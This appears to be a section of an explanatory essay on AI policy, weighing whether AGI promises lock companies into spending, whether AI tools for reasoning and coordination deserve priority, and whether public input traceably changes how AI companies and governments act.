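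Russell describes the second step in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He argues that AI companies can only "double down" because they have invested too much to admit a mistake and spend several years out of the market when they have investors to repay.

If Russell is right, a company that has promised its investors AGI can't easily pause when a safety test goes badly. But he was speaking in 2025, when he thought each improvement was small and expensive. AI has since proved famous theorems, so companies may have kept spending because they were getting results. This simpler explanation and the theory that companies are trapped by their promises both predict more investment. If progress stalled for several years, only the theory predicts that companies would keep spending.

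Because AGI is vaguely defined, its supporters have much more leeway in the last two steps than promoters of a battery that is too heavy to fly. Amodei said in early 2025 that the milestone could come as early as 2026. Supporters can say it has arrived if they use a loose definition, or that it is close if they use a strict one.

Researchers report that hype influences their field. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, 79% of respondents in one part of the AAAI survey said that public perceptions of AI don't match reality, and 90% said this mismatch hinders research. Of those 90%, 74% said that hype drives the direction of research. That is about two-thirds of respondents if the 90% refers to everyone who answered, or about half if it refers only to those who saw a mismatch. These answers are impressions, and researchers whose own subject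 is out of fashion have a reason to call competing subjects hyped.

Predictions of disaster can attract money and allies too. AAAI's panel mentions the suspicion that companies emphasise extreme dangers to make their work seem more important and to divert attention from harms they are already causing. The panel doubts this because it isn't obvious that a company benefits from telling people its product could end humanity. Safety researchers also have to persuade funders that the danger is real and that money would help.

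The theory is useful for noticing these pressures but hard to disprove. Success attracts more support, and failure may lead either to doubt or to a revised promise, so almost any outcome can be made to fit the theory. The AGI case gives good evidence that promises attract resources, but the evidence that promises trap companies is mostly the opinion of the companies' critics.

### Should AI for reasoning and coordination be a priority of its own?

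Most safety priorities aim to stop AI from doing harm. Some people who work on AI risk also want to speed up particular uses of AI that would help people think clearly and cooperate, such as forecasting, checking facts, brokering deals and verifying that countries keep their agreements. The argument is roughly:

1. Many dangers come from people making bad decisions together, and technical fixes alone won't remove them.
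2. AI could help people judge evidence and reach agreements they can trust.
3. These tools would be most valuable if they arrived before the most dangerous systems did.
4. The market may not build them in time, because some of them, such as tools for verifying treaties, have few paying customers.

The Delphi results support the first step. Experts rated competition between AI developers and states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, with both scoring 3.49 out of 5. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, but it wasn't among the five risks that stayed above 10% with practical precautions. So they seem to think precautions can reduce this risk.

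Critics can object that good reasoning is hard to confine to good purposes. A model that helps a diplomat find a compromise can also help a criminal plan a fraud, and funding better reasoning could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Coordination has the same problem, since conspirators planning a coup also need to trust one another. The safety leaders most wanted to prevent AI-enabled seizures of power.

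Another objection is that companies are already racing to make AI reason better, so extra money might change little. The safety leaders had a similar dispute about using AI to automate safety research. Some thought it could work, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

People may also trust the tools too much. When a forecasting system that is usually right gets something wrong, a whole government could make the same mistake, whereas human advisers would have disagreed.

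The proposal looks strongest for narrow tools that few customers would pay for. A system that lets two rival countries check each other's data centres without revealing trade secrets wouldn't help a hacker much, and no company has an obvious reason to build it. The objections seem stronger for work on better reasoning in general. Technical researchers may be open to some of this work. Studies of how AI systems interact with one another consistently ranked high in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, and AAAI's panel lists collaborative reasoning between people and computers as an open question.

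### Can anyone trace a change?

The third claim needs evidence that a company or government acted differently because of what people expected or wanted. Expert agreement alone isn't enough. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found that 98% of 51 experts agreed that companies developing AGI should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. If companies now do these things, the survey may have encouraged them. But some of the experts worked at those companies, so their answers may also have reflected what the companies already planned to do.

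Another obstacle is that the people who would suffer most from an accident depend on organisations that may have less to lose. In the Delphi study, experts thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were the most responsible for dealing with them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have said that public input changed the written rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one experimental model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's rules, and reported that the first showed less social bias. It later said that the project led it to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for Claude 3. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of over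 1,000 people with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI said that the participants largely agreed with the document and that it had made some changes where they didn't.

To trace such a change all the way, an outsider would need to know:

- what the public asked for,
- how the company changed its rules,
- whether the new rules changed the model's behaviour,
- whether the company would have made the change anyway.

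The second point is easy to check because the rules are published. Anthropic's two experimental models are good evidence on the third, because the company could compare the effects of two sets of rules, but they don't show what one added principle did to Claude 3. Nobody outside the companies can be sure about the fourth. The companies also decide which requests to accept, so they can adopt only the cheap ones.

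These projects also asked how a chatbot should behave, not what people expect from AGI. They show that public preferences can change a model's rules, but they don't show that hopes or fears about AGI determine how much a company spends on safety or when it delays a release.

Anthropic's interviews with its users come closer to measuring expectations. The company says that public debate lacks a vision of what "AI going well" means, and that it wanted to base one on what users hope for. The interviews' effect would be hard to trace even with the company's full cooperation. For example, users' most common worry was unreliability, but Anthropic already had strong commercial reasons to make Claude more reliable. Better evidence of the interviews' influence would be a change that users wanted but that cost the company money, such as a design that keeps people practising their own skills and makes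 them use Claude less.

The link between expectations and priorities is better documented in government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Many were enthusiastic about science and health care but concerned about jobs, national security and social stability. The report also treats AGI as a major uncertainty that could affect the benefits and drawbacks of AI. So public expectations reached people advising on state policy, though advisers can cite a survey to support a conclusion they had already reached.

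At the national level, public priorities have had less visible effect. Boston 25 News reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage, even though leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Many voters who want slower development therefore trust neither party to deliver it.
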